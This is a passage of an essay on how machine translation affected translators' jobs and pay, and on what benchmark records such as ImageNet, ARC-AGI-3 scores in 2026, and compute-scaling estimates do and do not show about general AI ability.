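Neither source shows how much of the recent fall is due to AI. Llanos-Paredes and Frey can compare places, but their data end in 2023 and cover only the first year of ChatGPT. The national figures are newer but can't separate AI from other causes. The best evidence on ChatGPT's effect comes from freelancers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of an online marketplace before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Translators completed fewer tasks and earned less, while web developers completed more and earned more, so a general slump in freelance work can't explain the translators' losses. The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on major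 online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after the release.

Many agencies no longer pay people to translate from scratch. They pay a lower rate for correcting a machine's draft, which the industry calls post-editing. One Czech subtitle translator told the newspaper that a big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. He would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour.

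Translated's records suggest that correcting a draft became about 1.75 times as fast between 2015 and early 2023. Those records don't cover the same kind of work, and they probably understate the gain, but pay seems to have fallen faster than the work sped up. Translators say that checking a draft properly is harder than translating. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled people take their place.

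Translation companies are under pressure as well. *AI's Improved Accuracy Squeezes Translation Industry in Japan*, on Nippon.com, reports on 100 companies whose combined sales fell by 9.7% from their peak in fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2025, while profits fell by 70.7%. The research firm behind the figures blames free machine translation of simple texts and the price competition that came with it. Still, 32 of the 100 companies increased their sales.

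In Sweden, 36% of translators in a union survey said AI had made it harder to get work, and 46% said it was pushing down pay. (People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such surveys.)

The American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021, according to an essay on the Oxford study published by Convoco. That is a rise of 10%, while American consumer prices rose by about 18%, so the industry shrank in real terms unless the figures already allow for inflation.

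Demand for translators hasn't fallen equally everywhere. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a splitting market, in which the cheap end is under threat but excellent translators are still needed. In a news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Frey expects people to remain necessary in regulated industries where exact wording matters.

Machine translation hurt translators' prospects years before it could match their quality, and many still have work years after Microsoft's claim of parity. Prices and clients' tolerance for mistakes seem to have mattered at least as much as the date of parity. I wouldn't expect error curves for speech or images to be any better at predicting when jobs will be lost.

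### Narrow progress and general ability

The best argument for treating progress on narrow tasks as evidence about AI in general is that methods spread to other tasks. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out that researchers developed and tested the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, on machine translation. People following translation research in 2017 could see this design when it was introduced.

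The Transformer's benchmark gain did not reflect its importance. The Transformer raised the BLEU record by 2.1 points, less than the 3.3 points Google's earlier system had gained the year before. That gain measured how well the new design translated German news, but not what else people could build with it.

An error rate on a fixed task is also a poor measure of the ability to handle new tasks. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019, shows a few examples of coloured grids before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winning error on ImageNet had fallen by a factor of 12.5 by the time the test appeared, but the winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, solved only about 20% of the puzzles, using brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

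Training ever larger language models didn't help much either, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The breakthrough came in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models worked through problems step by step before answering. Someone who saw image errors falling steadily in 2017 and concluded that general ability was near would have waited another seven years for a machine that could do these puzzles well.

It would be the opposite mistake to conclude from the flat records on ImageNet or Switchboard that AI has stopped improving. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is a good counterexample. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. At least two of ten human testers finished every game on their first try.

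The score for each level is the human player's number of moves divided by the AI's, then squared. A model that finishes every level in twice as many moves as a person scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that finishes only that level, in four times as many moves as a person, scores about 0.4%. The leading models scored about that much in March.

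| Date | Model | Score on the standard set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The July score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the November score and reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the same set-up with 81.2%. All of this happened in under nine months, and the ImageNet record didn't noticeably move in that time.

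These gains show that progress has not stopped, but they are weaker evidence of general ability than they seem. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games became public, so it may have trained the model on similar games. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model.

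Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own written notes between moves, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning. In the second set-up it used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call it a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. That seems right, and human baselines on photographs or telephone calls call for caution for the same reason.

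### Do exponential inputs give exponential gains?

Computing power and the efficiency of AI methods have grown exponentially for years, whatever happened on individual tests. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask what this growth means for AI in general. They estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Multiplied together and rounded down, these estimates imply about ten times as much "effective compute" every year.

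Exponential growth in computing gives only linear gains in ability if each further step in ability takes several times as much computing as the last. If ability grows in proportion to computing, the gains are exponential too. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, "or anything in-between", and say nobody can give a definitive answer.

Part of the disagreement is about units. The power law relating error to compute has two rough exponents for ImageNet, 0.2 and 0.08. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, errors would fall by 37% a year with the higher exponent and by 17% with the lower one. The same improvement could be called exponential when measured by the number of mistakes and linear when measured in log-odds.

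However, changing the units can't establish what new things the systems will be able to do. Neither ImageNet exponent would have predicted the jump in ARC-AGI scores when developers found new ways to use computing.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Growth could then be faster than exponential for a while, though they note that frictions in finite systems typically slow such growth, producing an S-shaped curve. They think it is unknown when AI progress would slow in this way.

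By their estimate, better hardware and methods alone would make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper every year, even if AI became no more capable. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years. Falling costs can change jobs a great deal without any benchmark record improving. The Japanese translation companies, for example, lost business partly because translation good enough for simple texts had become free.
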